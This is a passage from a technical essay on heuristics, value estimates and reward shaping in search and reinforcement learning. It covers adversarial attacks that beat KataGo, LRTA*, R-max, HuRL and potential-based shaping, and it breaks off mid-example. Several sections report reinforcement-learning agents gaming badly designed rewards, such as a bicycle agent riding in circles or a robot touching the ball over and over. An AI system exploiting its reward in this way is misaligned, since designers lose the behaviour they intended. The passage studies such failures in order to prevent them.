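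Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of games. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72% of another 50 with 10 million. More search therefore helped, but at 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is far too slow for a practical defence.

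In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The leaves that the search averages are mostly positions where the ring is still on the board, and the network makes the same error on all of them. The search gets a correct value only from lines that reach the capture or come very close to it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits. But attackers won again after further training, and Tseng and colleagues also beat two other defences. The table gives the results for attacks on rings of stones.

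| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on later attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
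| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences. Some attacks also depended on limited search. One won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones and then exploited the rule against repeating a position.

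The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether the Go programs of 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness.

The last row of the table shows the result of a test of one explanation. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches, learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it lost in the same way. They now consider self-play the more likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistake.

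## Optimistic and pessimistic value estimates in reinforcement learning

A learning agent uses its value estimates to decide which actions to try, much as a search program uses its heuristic, and it improves those estimates with experience. The starting estimates affect which actions it tries first and can keep it from ever trying others.

Suppose an agent can take route A, which returns a reward of 10, or route B, which returns 6. It always takes the route with the higher estimated reward and then replaces that estimate with the reward it received. If it starts with estimates of 4 for A and 5 for B, it takes B, corrects B's estimate to 6, and never tries A. If both estimates start at 12, it tries each route once and settles on A.

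In terms of reward, an admissible estimate is never too low. As in A*, admissibility is more than the agent strictly needs, since any starting estimate for A above 6 makes the agent try A eventually. The agent stays with B only if B's true return is at least as high as A's estimate, so it loses at most the amount by which A's estimate is too low. This is the additive bound for A* with the signs reversed. With a starting estimate of 4, the bound on the loss is 6, and the actual loss is 4.

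### Learning real-time A*

Learning real-time A* (LRTA*) lies between search and learning and makes the connection between them exact. *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Korf, 1988) describes an agent that must move before it has a complete plan. LRTA* works with costs and repeats three steps until it reaches a goal.

1. For each neighbour m of the current state n, add the cost of the edge from n to m to the estimate h(m).
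2. Store the lowest of these sums as the new h(n).
3. Move to the neighbour that gave the lowest sum.

The agent then makes the journey again from a start state, keeping the stored estimates. (An earlier version, for a single journey, stores the second-lowest sum, because the agent has just used up the best way on from n. That can leave estimates too high for later journeys.)

LRTA* always reaches a goal, whatever finite estimates it starts with, if the graph is finite, every edge cost is positive and a goal is reachable from every state. To see why, suppose the agent went round a loop forever. When it leaves the state with the lowest estimate in the loop, it replaces that estimate with the next state's estimate plus the edge cost, which is higher. The lowest estimate therefore rises on every lap until leaving the loop looks better than staying.

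Finding the cheapest path is harder. Korf proves that over repeated journeys the estimates become exact along every cheapest path from the start states if the starting estimates are admissible and the agent breaks ties at random. Updates keep admissible estimates admissible, because the lowest sum assigned to n is never more than the true cost of the cheapest path from n. As long as an estimate on a cheapest path is too low, the path looks at least as good as it is, so the agent keeps returning and correcting the estimate. If an estimate is too high, the agent may never visit that state to correct it.

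The four-state graph from the section on A* shows both cases. The path through A costs 1 + 3 and the path through B costs 2 + 3. With h(A) = 5 and h(B) = 2, the agent compares 1 + 5 = 6 with 2 + 2 = 4 and goes through B, where it raises h(B) to 3. On every later journey it compares 6 with 5 and goes through B again. With h(A) = 3.9 instead, it also goes through B first, but on the second journey it compares 4.9 with 5, goes through A and lowers h(A) to 3. For all five sets of estimates in the earlier table, LRTA* settles on the same path that A* returns.

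Acting before planning the whole route makes the first journey longer. Korf's single-journey version, looking 22 moves ahead on the 15-puzzle, averaged 106 moves, twice the optimal 53. On the 24-puzzle it averaged about 400 moves, against an estimated optimum of 100. These were still the first solutions of that puzzle by heuristic search.

Later researchers gave up admissibility so that agents could learn faster, just as weighted A* gives it up to search faster. In *Controlling the learning process of real-time heuristic search*, Shimbo and Ishida weight the heuristic, which reduces exploration and speeds up convergence. The agent may settle on a suboptimal path, but they prove a bound on its cost. In *Weighted Lateral Learning in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Bulitko and Sampley combine weighting with learning from several neighbours, so that the agent escapes more quickly from regions where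 the estimates are misleadingly low.

### Actions with random results

Barto, Bradtke and Singh extended LRTA* to actions with random results in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (1995). In real-time dynamic programming, or RTDP, the agent updates the expected cost V of its current state s to

V(s) ← min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a. It then takes the action that achieved the minimum, and chance determines the next state.

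Bonet and Hansen compare this with value iteration, the standard method, which repeatedly applies the same update to every state. Value iteration converges to the true costs from any starting values that are zero at the goals, whether they are too high or too low, as long as it keeps updating every state. RTDP needs admissible starting values because the agent's actions determine which states are updated, and an estimate that is too high can keep a state from ever being updated.

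If its initial value estimates are admissible and all costs are positive, RTDP converges to an optimal policy for every state that policy can reach from the start state, without necessarily visiting the rest.

### Optimism as a way to explore

RTDP still requires the probability of each outcome. In most reinforcement learning the agent has to learn these probabilities, and optimistic starting values are an old way to make it explore. Textbooks presented this as a useful trick until Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proved a guarantee for it in *R-max*. Their algorithm requires the highest possible reward, R_max, as an input.

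1. Assume that every action in every state earns R_max and leads to an imaginary state where every action earns R_max forever.
2. Compute the best policy under these assumptions and follow it for T steps, or until another action becomes known.
3. Record what happens. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, mark it as known there and replace the assumptions about it with the observed reward and frequencies. Go back to step 2.

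The agent never explicitly decides whether to explore. If its policy keeps to known actions, its model is accurate for everything it does, so it earns about what the model predicts. Because the model is optimistic everywhere else, that prediction is at least about as high as the best policy's true reward. If the policy doesn't keep to known actions, the agent has a good chance of trying an unknown one and learning from it, which can't go on indefinitely because the number of unknown actions is limited. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max comes within 2ε of the best average reward after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Here T is how long the best policy needs to get within ε of its long-run average.

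The polynomial can be very large. With N states, an action becomes known only after at least (4·N·T·R_max/ε)³ trials. For 10 states, T = 10, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, each action needs 64 billion trials in each state. Programs can use far fewer, but the proof then no longer applies. Rao and Whiteson add that R-max performs poorly in practice because it explores randomly within each state until it has learned the results with confidence.

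A better heuristic reduces the exploration. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give the agent an admissible heuristic U(s, a), which is never below the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They count the steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. For R-max, ignoring logarithmic factors, that number is at most proportional to

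V_max³ · S · K / (ε³ (1 − γ)³),

where V_max is an upper limit on U, S is the number of states, and K is the number of state-action pairs with U(s, a) ≥ V*(s) − ε. Pairs with a lower U don't count, because the agent can rule them out without learning about them. A* similarly never expands a state whose score is above C* when its heuristic is admissible. If the agent with two routes knew that B could return at most 8, it would never have to try B after finding that A returns 10.

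Strehl and colleagues also analyse Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm whose bound depends on the total amount by which U exceeds V*. If U exceeds V* by only ε for every pair, all the pairs still count towards K, so the R-max bound improves little, but the Delayed Q-learning bound becomes much smaller.

The heuristic can also enter through potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward without changing the best policy. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008) adapted shaping to R-max in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Grzes and Kudenko (2009) explain in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that Asmuth and colleagues proved R-max keeps its guarantee if the potential is admissible, meaning never below the true value of a state. An agent that starts with values that are too low may never try the best policy.

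Grzes and Kudenko obtain an admissible potential for a robot by assuming a map with no walls and actions that always work as intended. Heuristics for search come from similar relaxations. The robot corrects the map as it learns. Because a correction could occasionally push the potential below the true value, the algorithm also strengthens the no-walls assumption if too many episodes pass without anything new becoming known.

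### The bias from choosing the highest estimate

The argument for optimism assumes that the agent's estimates were deliberately set too high and that experience lowers them. Learning can also raise estimates. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and moves it towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be too high.

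Suppose a state has m actions with the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error that is uniform between −e and e. Write each error as −e + 2e·u, with u uniform between 0 and 1. The largest u is below x only if all m of them are, which has probability x^m. Its average is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − x^m) dx = m/(m + 1),

and the average error of the highest estimate is

−e + 2e · m/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1).

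The bias is zero with one action, e/3 with two, 0.82e with 10, and 0.98e with 100. Updates then pass the bias from state to state. If e = 1, every state has 10 actions, and every update introduces new errors of this size, the bias B settles where B = γ(B + 0.82). With γ = 0.99, the estimates end up about 81 too high.

Bias can change which action looks best only when it is unequal, and states with more actions or noisier estimates are overestimated more. Suppose state X has a single action worth 0.5, state Y has 10 actions that are all worth 0, and e = 1. The average estimate is 0.5 for X and 0.82 for Y, so an agent is likely to choose Y.

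Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two independent sets of estimates. One set chooses the action and the other supplies its value. When all the actions are equally good, the bias disappears, since the second set's error for the chosen action is zero on average. When they aren't, the estimate is too low on average, because the first set sometimes picks a worse action. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with e = 1, the first set picks the wrong one one time in eight, so the average estimate is 0.875 instead of 1. The ordinary maximum used in Q-learning would be only 0.04 too high, so Double Q-learning has the larger error in this case.

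Many current algorithms for robot control go further in the same direction by training two networks and using the lower of their estimates. For a single action with the errors above, the lower of two estimates is e/3 too low on average. These algorithms' estimates are therefore somewhat pessimistic, and the algorithms rely on random variation in their actions to keep exploring.

### Learning from fixed data

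An agent that can try actions will often discover its overestimates. When it goes to Y expecting 0.82, it receives 0, and enough visits bring the estimates down. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of earlier drivers or robots, and can't test actions itself. It may overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in the records, choose that action because of the error, and never correct the estimate.

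A short inequality separates the two kinds of error. Let V(a) be the true value of action a and E(a) its estimate. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest estimate. Since E(â) ≥ E(a*),

V(a*) − V(â) ≤ [ V(a*) − E(a*) ] + [ E(â) − V(â) ].

The loss is at most the amount by which the best action is underestimated plus the amount by which the chosen action is overestimated. Optimistic estimates make the first term zero or negative, and an agent that acts on them reduces the second by finding out what its chosen action is worth. An offline program cannot do this because it learns only from existing records. Pessimistic estimates make the second term zero or negative from the outset, leaving the first, which is small if the records cover the best action well, even if they contain little about the others.

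Suppose the records contain many trips on route B, which returns 6, and none on route C, which returns 1. If a network estimates C at 8, an agent that keeps learning as it acts takes C once, gets 5 less than B would have returned, and corrects the estimate. A policy trained offline and deployed without further learning takes C every time. A pessimistic program gives routes without records the lowest possible value, so it takes B. But route A, which returns 10, is also missing from the records, so the program gives it the lowest value too and never finds the better route.

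In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) mention several ways to build in this pessimism. Some methods make value iteration itself pessimistic, some penalise actions outside the data, and some also train a network to detect states outside it. They judged that such methods were not yet scalable or robust enough for high-dimensional problems.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

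Cheng and colleagues also argue for pessimism in an agent that can act. Their method, HuRL, takes a heuristic h(s), a guess at V*(s), and changes both the reward and the discount factor:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)],  γ̃ = λγ.

Here E[h(s′)] is the average heuristic value of the next state and λ lies between 0 and 1. The agent acts as if each step ended the episode with probability 1 − λ, in which case it received the heuristic value of the state it had reached as a final reward. The agent faces the original problem when λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on h to estimate the value of what follows.

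A smaller λ makes the problem shorter and easier to learn. Rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and HuRL replaces the discount γ with λγ, so with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 the horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. HuRL can use any suitable learning algorithm for the changed problem, and it raises λ towards 1 during training so that the heuristic's influence fades.

Write Ṽ for values in the changed problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss of any policy π in the original problem is the sum of two parts, V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias, where s₀ is the start and

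regret = λ [ Ṽ*(s₀) − Ṽ^π(s₀) ] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · avg[ Ṽ* − Ṽ^π ],

bias = V*(s₀) − Ṽ*(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) · avg[ h − Ṽ* ].

The averages are over the states that π visits in the original problem or, in the second line, the states it moves to next. Regret measures how far the agent is from solving the changed problem, and tends to be smaller for a given amount of experience when λ is small. Bias comes from solving the changed problem instead of the original one. It disappears when λ = 1 or h = V*, and can be large when λ is small and h is poor. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and h within 1 of V* everywhere, the paper's general bound still allows a bias of about 35, where the highest possible value is 100.

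A second bound shows which errors matter:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ · ( Σ (λγ)^{t−1} [V* − h] along the best policy's path + Σ γ^{t−1} [h − Ṽ*] along the agent's own path ),

where the sums start at t = 1 and both are expected values. The first sum is the underestimate on the best path and the second is the overestimate on the agent's path, as in the inequality for a single choice. Cheng and colleagues can't control the second sum directly, because the agent's path changes as it learns. They remove it by requiring h to be improvable, which means that

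h(s) ≤ max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] ].

This guarantees that h never exceeds Ṽ*, so the second sum can't be positive. The true value function of any policy, however bad, is improvable, and some pessimistic methods for offline learning also produce improvable heuristics. Cheng and colleagues conclude that inadmissible heuristics are desirable for learning a policy, a conclusion they call counter-intuitive from the perspective of planning.

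By Cheng and colleagues' own theorem, adding the same constant to h at every state changes neither the regret nor the bias. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, adding the maximum value of 100 to a nonnegative pessimistic heuristic makes it admissible, and it guides the agent as well as before. The guidance therefore depends on the differences in h between states. The order of the states is not enough, although Cheng and colleagues write that it is, because doubling h keeps the order and can still change the best policy. The heuristic should be high along good paths relative to the other states the agent might reach, and improvability is one way to keep it from being too high elsewhere. In a task with an end state whose value stays at zero, adding a constant to all the other states does matter, as it does in A*.

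### A chain of ten states

An example in the same paper uses ten states in a row. The agent starts in state 3 and can move left or right, and states 1 and 10 end the task. Moving left from state 2 gives a reward of 0.1, and moving right from state 4 gives a reward of −0.2. Rewards further to the right make up for this penalty when γ = 0.9, so the best policy is to always move right.

With h = 0 and λ = 0.5, the discount factor falls to 0.45 and the agent goes left. From the start state, going left is worth 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. Going right begins with a penalty worth −0.09, and even a reward of 0.1 on every later step would add less than 0.04.

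Cheng and colleagues then tried two other heuristics, both pessimistic and improvable because they are value functions of real policies. With the value function of this short-sighted policy and λ = 0.5, the agent still doesn't find the best policy. It does find the best policy at λ = 0.5 or lower when the heuristic is the value function of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns even less from the start than the short-sighted one, but its values follow the same trend along the chain as V*. Pessimism alone is evidently not enough, and a better policy doesn't always give a better heuristic.

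### Simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robot tasks and ran each method 30 times. The underlying algorithm was soft actor-critic, a common method that rewards an agent for keeping its actions partly random.

In the first task, a robot arm gets −1 per step until it reaches a target, so the reward doesn't indicate which movements bring it closer. The heuristic subtracts 100 times the distance from the arm's tip to the target. HuRL reached the best performance much faster than the standard algorithm, which struggled to learn. Potential-based shaping with the same heuristic also struggled.

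The other four tasks involve moving simulated bodies, such as a hopping leg and a humanoid. For these, Cheng and colleagues saved policies from earlier training runs, recorded the rewards those policies earned, and trained a network to predict them. All the HuRL agents here also started by imitating the recorded actions. Using the network as a heuristic sped up learning overall, but only slightly on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and on the swimming robot the agent may have settled on a worse policy. With h = 0 and the same kind of schedule for λ, the agent did no better than imitation followed by ordinary training, so the shorter horizon alone doesn't explain the gains. On the hopping task, the best λ stayed near 0.95, and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98.

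These robot experiments show that combining a heuristic with a shorter horizon can speed up learning, but they provide less evidence about pessimism. The network predicts what mediocre policies earned, so it probably underestimates V* in most states, but it can also overestimate it. The comparison also includes no deliberately optimistic heuristic. Cheng and colleagues tuned two extra HuRL settings for each task.

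### Whether acting corrects the estimate

Korf requires admissible estimates and Cheng and colleagues recommend inadmissible ones, although both study agents that act. Both may be right if optimism is safe when acting on an estimate reveals its error and harmful when it doesn't. LRTA* overwrites a state's estimate whenever the agent visits it. In HuRL, h is part of the reward, so an overrated state gives the agent the same excessive bonus on every visit until the schedule for λ removes it.

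Suppose each of the two routes from the start of this section passes through a state with a heuristic value, there is no discounting, and λ = 0.5. An agent that has solved the changed problem values each route at half its heuristic value plus half its true return.

| Estimates for A and B | Agent that overwrites its estimates | Agent with the estimates in its reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 5 | stays with B | takes A (7 against 5.5) |
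| 12 and 12 | settles on A | takes A (11 against 9) |
| 12 and 20 | settles on A | takes B (11 against 13) |

The pessimistic estimates trap the first agent but not the second, while a large overestimate of B traps the second but not the first. The reconciliation holds in this example, but the second agent escapes the trap in the first row only because it has tried both routes. HuRL leaves that exploration to the underlying algorithm, which acts partly at random. A greedy agent with pessimistic estimates and no other reason to explore would get stuck under either scheme.

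The rule also needs to account for the time and losses involved in exposing an error. R-max eventually exposes every overestimate that affects its choices, but in a large problem this could take the entire time it is in use. In chess or Go, a program's misjudgement may become clear only after it has lost the game, as happened to KataGo when an attacker captured its ring of stones.

Korf's proof excludes graphs where the agent can enter a region from which it can't reach a goal. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge a similar restriction. No agent without prior knowledge can be expected to avoid an action that leads permanently to a poor part of the environment, so they measure R-max against what a policy can earn from the worst starting state. Their result is mainly of interest where every state remains reachable from every other. In other environments, an optimistic agent may learn an action's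 true value only by taking it, and may then be unable to recover.

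## Rewards that contain a heuristic

An agent that uses a heuristic only as a guide can correct it through experience, as in LRTA*. If the designer adds the heuristic to the reward instead, experience can't correct it, because the agent actually receives that reward. The addition can also change which behaviour is best.

Suppose a reward of 10 lies in a room behind a door. An agent that estimates the value of being at the door as 10 walks up to it and then goes through, because waiting outside brings no reward. If the designer instead gives the agent a reward of 10 each time it reaches the door, the agent can get more by stepping back and approaching again than by going in once.

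Designers take this risk because adding extra rewards for progress, called reward shaping, can make learning much faster. When the only reward is at the goal, an agent that begins by acting at random may go a very long time without getting a reward to learn from.

### Paying for progress

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no punishment for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

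Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example from robot football. The designer wants the robot to score goals but adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot can then collect more reward by touching the ball over and over than by scoring.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move between positions earns a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal earns 100. The table shows the effect of adding a bonus of 3 for moving right, with and without a matching penalty for moving left.

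| Move | Original reward | Bonus only | Bonus and charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right, then left | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With only the bonus, riding straight to the goal from the first position earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106, and each detour back and forth adds 1. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by delaying the finish. With the charge, each detour reduces the total by 2, as it did in the original problem.

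The harm depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and riding to the goal about 103, so the agent still finishes. With a discount factor of 0.999, going back and forth is worth about 501 and riding to the goal about 106, so the agent never finishes. A designer who tested the bonus only with the lower discount factor would miss the problem.

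### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of a safe bonus. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over H steps, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^H Φ(s_H) − γ^{H−1} Φ(s_{H−1})]

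= γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the two end terms remain (a telescoping sum). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term at the far end shrinks to zero as H grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best, and Klassen adds that a nearly best one remains nearly best.

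Without discounting, the term for the final state doesn't shrink, so the potential must be the same in every state where an episode can end. Designers usually set that value to zero. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal produce the last column of the table.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus without this form changes the best policy for some choice of transition probabilities and original rewards. The intuition for the undiscounted case, given in the slides from Brown University, is that the bonuses have to cancel out around every loop.

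The factor γ is easy to forget. If a designer pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s) in a discounted problem, the extras add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Φ(s_{t+1}).

The agent therefore receives an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every step it spends in a state, or 0.5 per step when Φ = 50 and γ = 0.99. Even a reward this small can completely change the best policy, as the following example with three states shows.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential is V* itself. The expected reward for a step, including the extra, is then r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Since nobody knows V* in advance, Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. On a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8, they divided the Manhattan distance to the goal by 0.8 and changed the sign, so a square 8 steps away had a potential of −10. They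 also tried half that potential. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on the share of the five subgoals (the four flags and the goal) still to be reached. Both kinds of potential reduced learning time substantially.

The same algebra explains what an inadmissible heuristic does to A*. With γ = 1, costs as negative rewards and Φ = −h, the cost of each edge from n to m becomes

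c(n, m) + h(m) − h(n).

On any path from the start to a goal, these adjusted costs add up to the path's real cost minus h(start). A* expands states in the same order as uniform-cost search on the graph with adjusted costs. The adjusted costs are all nonnegative exactly when the heuristic is consistent.

In the four-state graph with h(A) = 5, h(B) = 2 and h(S) = 0, the edges through A now cost 6 and −2, and those through B cost 4 and 1. The path through A still has the lower total cost, 4 against 5, but A* returns the path through B before it reaches the −2 edge beyond A.

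### Leaf evaluation as a reward

The telescoping sum also holds over a finite number of steps, which connects shaping to the limited lookahead of game programs. Suppose a planner looks H steps ahead, adds up the discounted rewards and then adds γ^H L(s_H), where L is its leaf evaluation. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compare this with a planner that has no leaf evaluation but receives potential-based rewards with Φ = L. For any sequence of H steps,

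total with shaped rewards = total with leaf evaluation − L(s₀).

Every sequence the planner considers begins at the current state s₀, so subtracting L(s₀) doesn't affect which one looks best. An agent that applies a heuristic at its leaves therefore makes the same choices as one that receives the change in the heuristic at every step. Sorg and colleagues point out that a constant offset could change the decisions of some approximate planners, but not those of the three they study.

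This equivalence limits what potential-based shaping can achieve. Shaping preserves the best policy, but an agent with limited lookahead may not find that policy. The agent in the section on game trees, which chose the wrong move when it looked two steps ahead, would make the same mistake if the designer rewarded it for changes in its estimates.

### Better rewards for limited planners

If an agent can't plan perfectly, the designer's real goal may not be the best reward to give it. Sorg and colleagues define the optimal reward as the one that makes a particular agent in a particular environment earn the most by the designer's own standard:

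R* = argmax over R of E[ designer's return | the agent plans with R ].

The designer's own reward is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can't do worse than it. Leaf evaluations are also among the candidates, since each is equivalent to a potential-based reward, but general rewards can change the planner's choices in ways that leaf evaluations can't. Suppose two sequences run from s₁ to s₃, one through s₂ and the other through s₄, and the designer is indifferent between them. A potential adds γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₁) to both, so the planner still values them equally. A general reward can add a bonus for passing through s₂, so that the planner chooses that route.

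Whether this freedom is useful depends on what kind of errors the planner makes. Sorg and colleagues consider three planners.

- **Full finite-horizon planning** works out every possible outcome for H steps. Its only error is that it stops there. Using V* at the leaves removes that error completely, so no other reward can improve on it.
- **Sparse sampling** draws a few random outcomes for each action. This adds noise at every level of the tree, and taking the highest of several noisy values produces the same upward bias as in Q-learning.
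- **UCT** averages the results of all its visits, including early ones that followed poor actions.

The errors of sparse sampling and UCT arise throughout the tree, where even a perfect leaf evaluation can't correct them.

The experiments used 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The designer's reward was 1 for reaching the goal, and the agent returned to the start whenever it reached the goal or fell into a pit. Pits are hard for these planners because one sampled path that falls in can make a good route look bad. As the agent acted, a learning algorithm adjusted the agent's reward to increase the designer's return. One version could set a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. Another could adjust only a potential, which amounts to looking for the best leaf evaluation. Sorg and colleagues also tried the exact V* at the leaves,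 along with values learned by a standard algorithm.

In the sparse sampling experiments, each action failed with probability 0.2, and the planner drew two outcomes per action. Averaged over 100 trials, general rewards did better than every kind of leaf evaluation at each depth from 1 to 4. Searching deeper helped agents that used the designer's plain reward but hurt those that used V* at the leaves. The agents with V* did better at depth 1 than at depth 3 because the extra steps added more sampling error than they removed.

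The UCT tests used 100 sampled sequences per decision and mazes in which actions never failed, so only the averaging error remained. With general rewards, the agent approached the best possible behaviour at every depth up to 15. At depth 5, a leaf evaluation tuned for this planner beat V*, the exact heuristic. V* is admissible and as informative as possible, but it was not the best heuristic for a planner that makes other errors.

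These mazes have only 25 squares, so a table can hold a reward for every move. Larger problems would need a more compact form of reward. The method also depends on measuring the designer's return throughout. The agent's reward can differ from the designer's because a second process keeps checking the results against what the designer wants, a check that is missing when a designer only guesses at a helpful reward.

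### When shaping hurts learning

A bonus that preserves the best policy can still make that policy harder to learn. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes several limitations of potential-based shaping. It cites Wiewiora's result that Q-learning with shaping makes exactly the same updates as unshaped Q-learning with different starting values. Shaping is equivalent to adding Φ(s) to the starting estimate of every action in s, so it has the same advantages and dangers as optimistic and pessimistic starting values.

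Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more or less likely according to the total reward that followed it. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the average adjustment unchanged but can make individual adjustments noisier. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the return of every action in s. The effect of this subtraction on the adjustments cancels out on average across actions, but not in any single trial.

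Suppose a state has two equally likely actions, with returns of 12 and 10, and the episode ends after either one. In one standard representation of the policy, the adjustment is half the return if the agent takes the better action and minus half the return if it takes the worse one.

| Potential | After the better action | After the worse action | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
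| 0 | 6 | −5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −20 | 16 | −15 | 0.5 | 15.5 |

A potential close to the true value removes the noise. A poor one can nearly triple it, and the agent then needs about eight times as many trials to estimate the direction equally well.

Gupta and colleagues also compared three ways of using a designer's bonus. The first adds the bonus to the reward, the second uses it as a potential, and the third, their own method, learns how much weight to give it. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the maximum score is 500. In MountainCar, the agent has to build up speed to drive out of a valley, and a score near 1 means it succeeds.

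| Task and bonus | Added to the reward | Used as a potential | Learned weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, for good actions | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, for bad actions | 9.0 | 500.0 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, for good actions | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, for high speed | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In CartPole, using the bonus as a potential reverses its effect. These bonuses depend on the action as well as the state, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply. If the potential is Φ(s, a), the telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s, a), where a is the action the agent is choosing. A bonus for an action, good or bad, therefore becomes a penalty for taking it. Gupta and colleagues likewise attribute the failures to the dependence on actions.

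The speed bonus in MountainCar is harder to interpret. Speed is part of the car's state, so if the bonus depended only on speed, it left the best policy unchanged and the agent failed to find it.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this work as showing that a reward that preserves the best policy can still harm learning. The result about noise supports that conclusion better than the CartPole scores do, because the scores come from bonuses that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

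The method that learns weights has two levels, like the method of Sorg and colleagues. The inner level trains a policy on a mixture of the original reward and the bonus. The outer level adjusts the mixture to raise the policy's score on the original reward alone, and it favours mixtures that work even when the agent looks only a short way ahead.

In one grid, the designer gave a bonus of 50 for each visit to the centre and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding this bonus directly can lead an agent to circle around the centre, but the method learned to penalise entering it. On a simulated running robot, Gupta and colleagues made the penalty for effort four times as large, and only the two versions of their method still made progress. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions that if the outer level of such methods compares separate training runs, chance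 differences between the runs can obscure the effect of the bonus.

### Blending reward with value

The examples so far involve bonuses that a designer added on purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a reward that accidentally includes some of each state's value. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. The true reward r reflects only terminal goals. The value V* is also high in states that merely lead to reward. A proxy reward r̂ blends the two if

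c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*,

for some positive c, some constant k and a degree of blending β above 0 and at most 1. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best, so only β matters.

Their example has three states. The agent can move or stay, and it aims to earn the highest average reward per step.

1. The common state gives a reward of 0. If the agent chooses to move, it leaves with probability ε and otherwise remains there.
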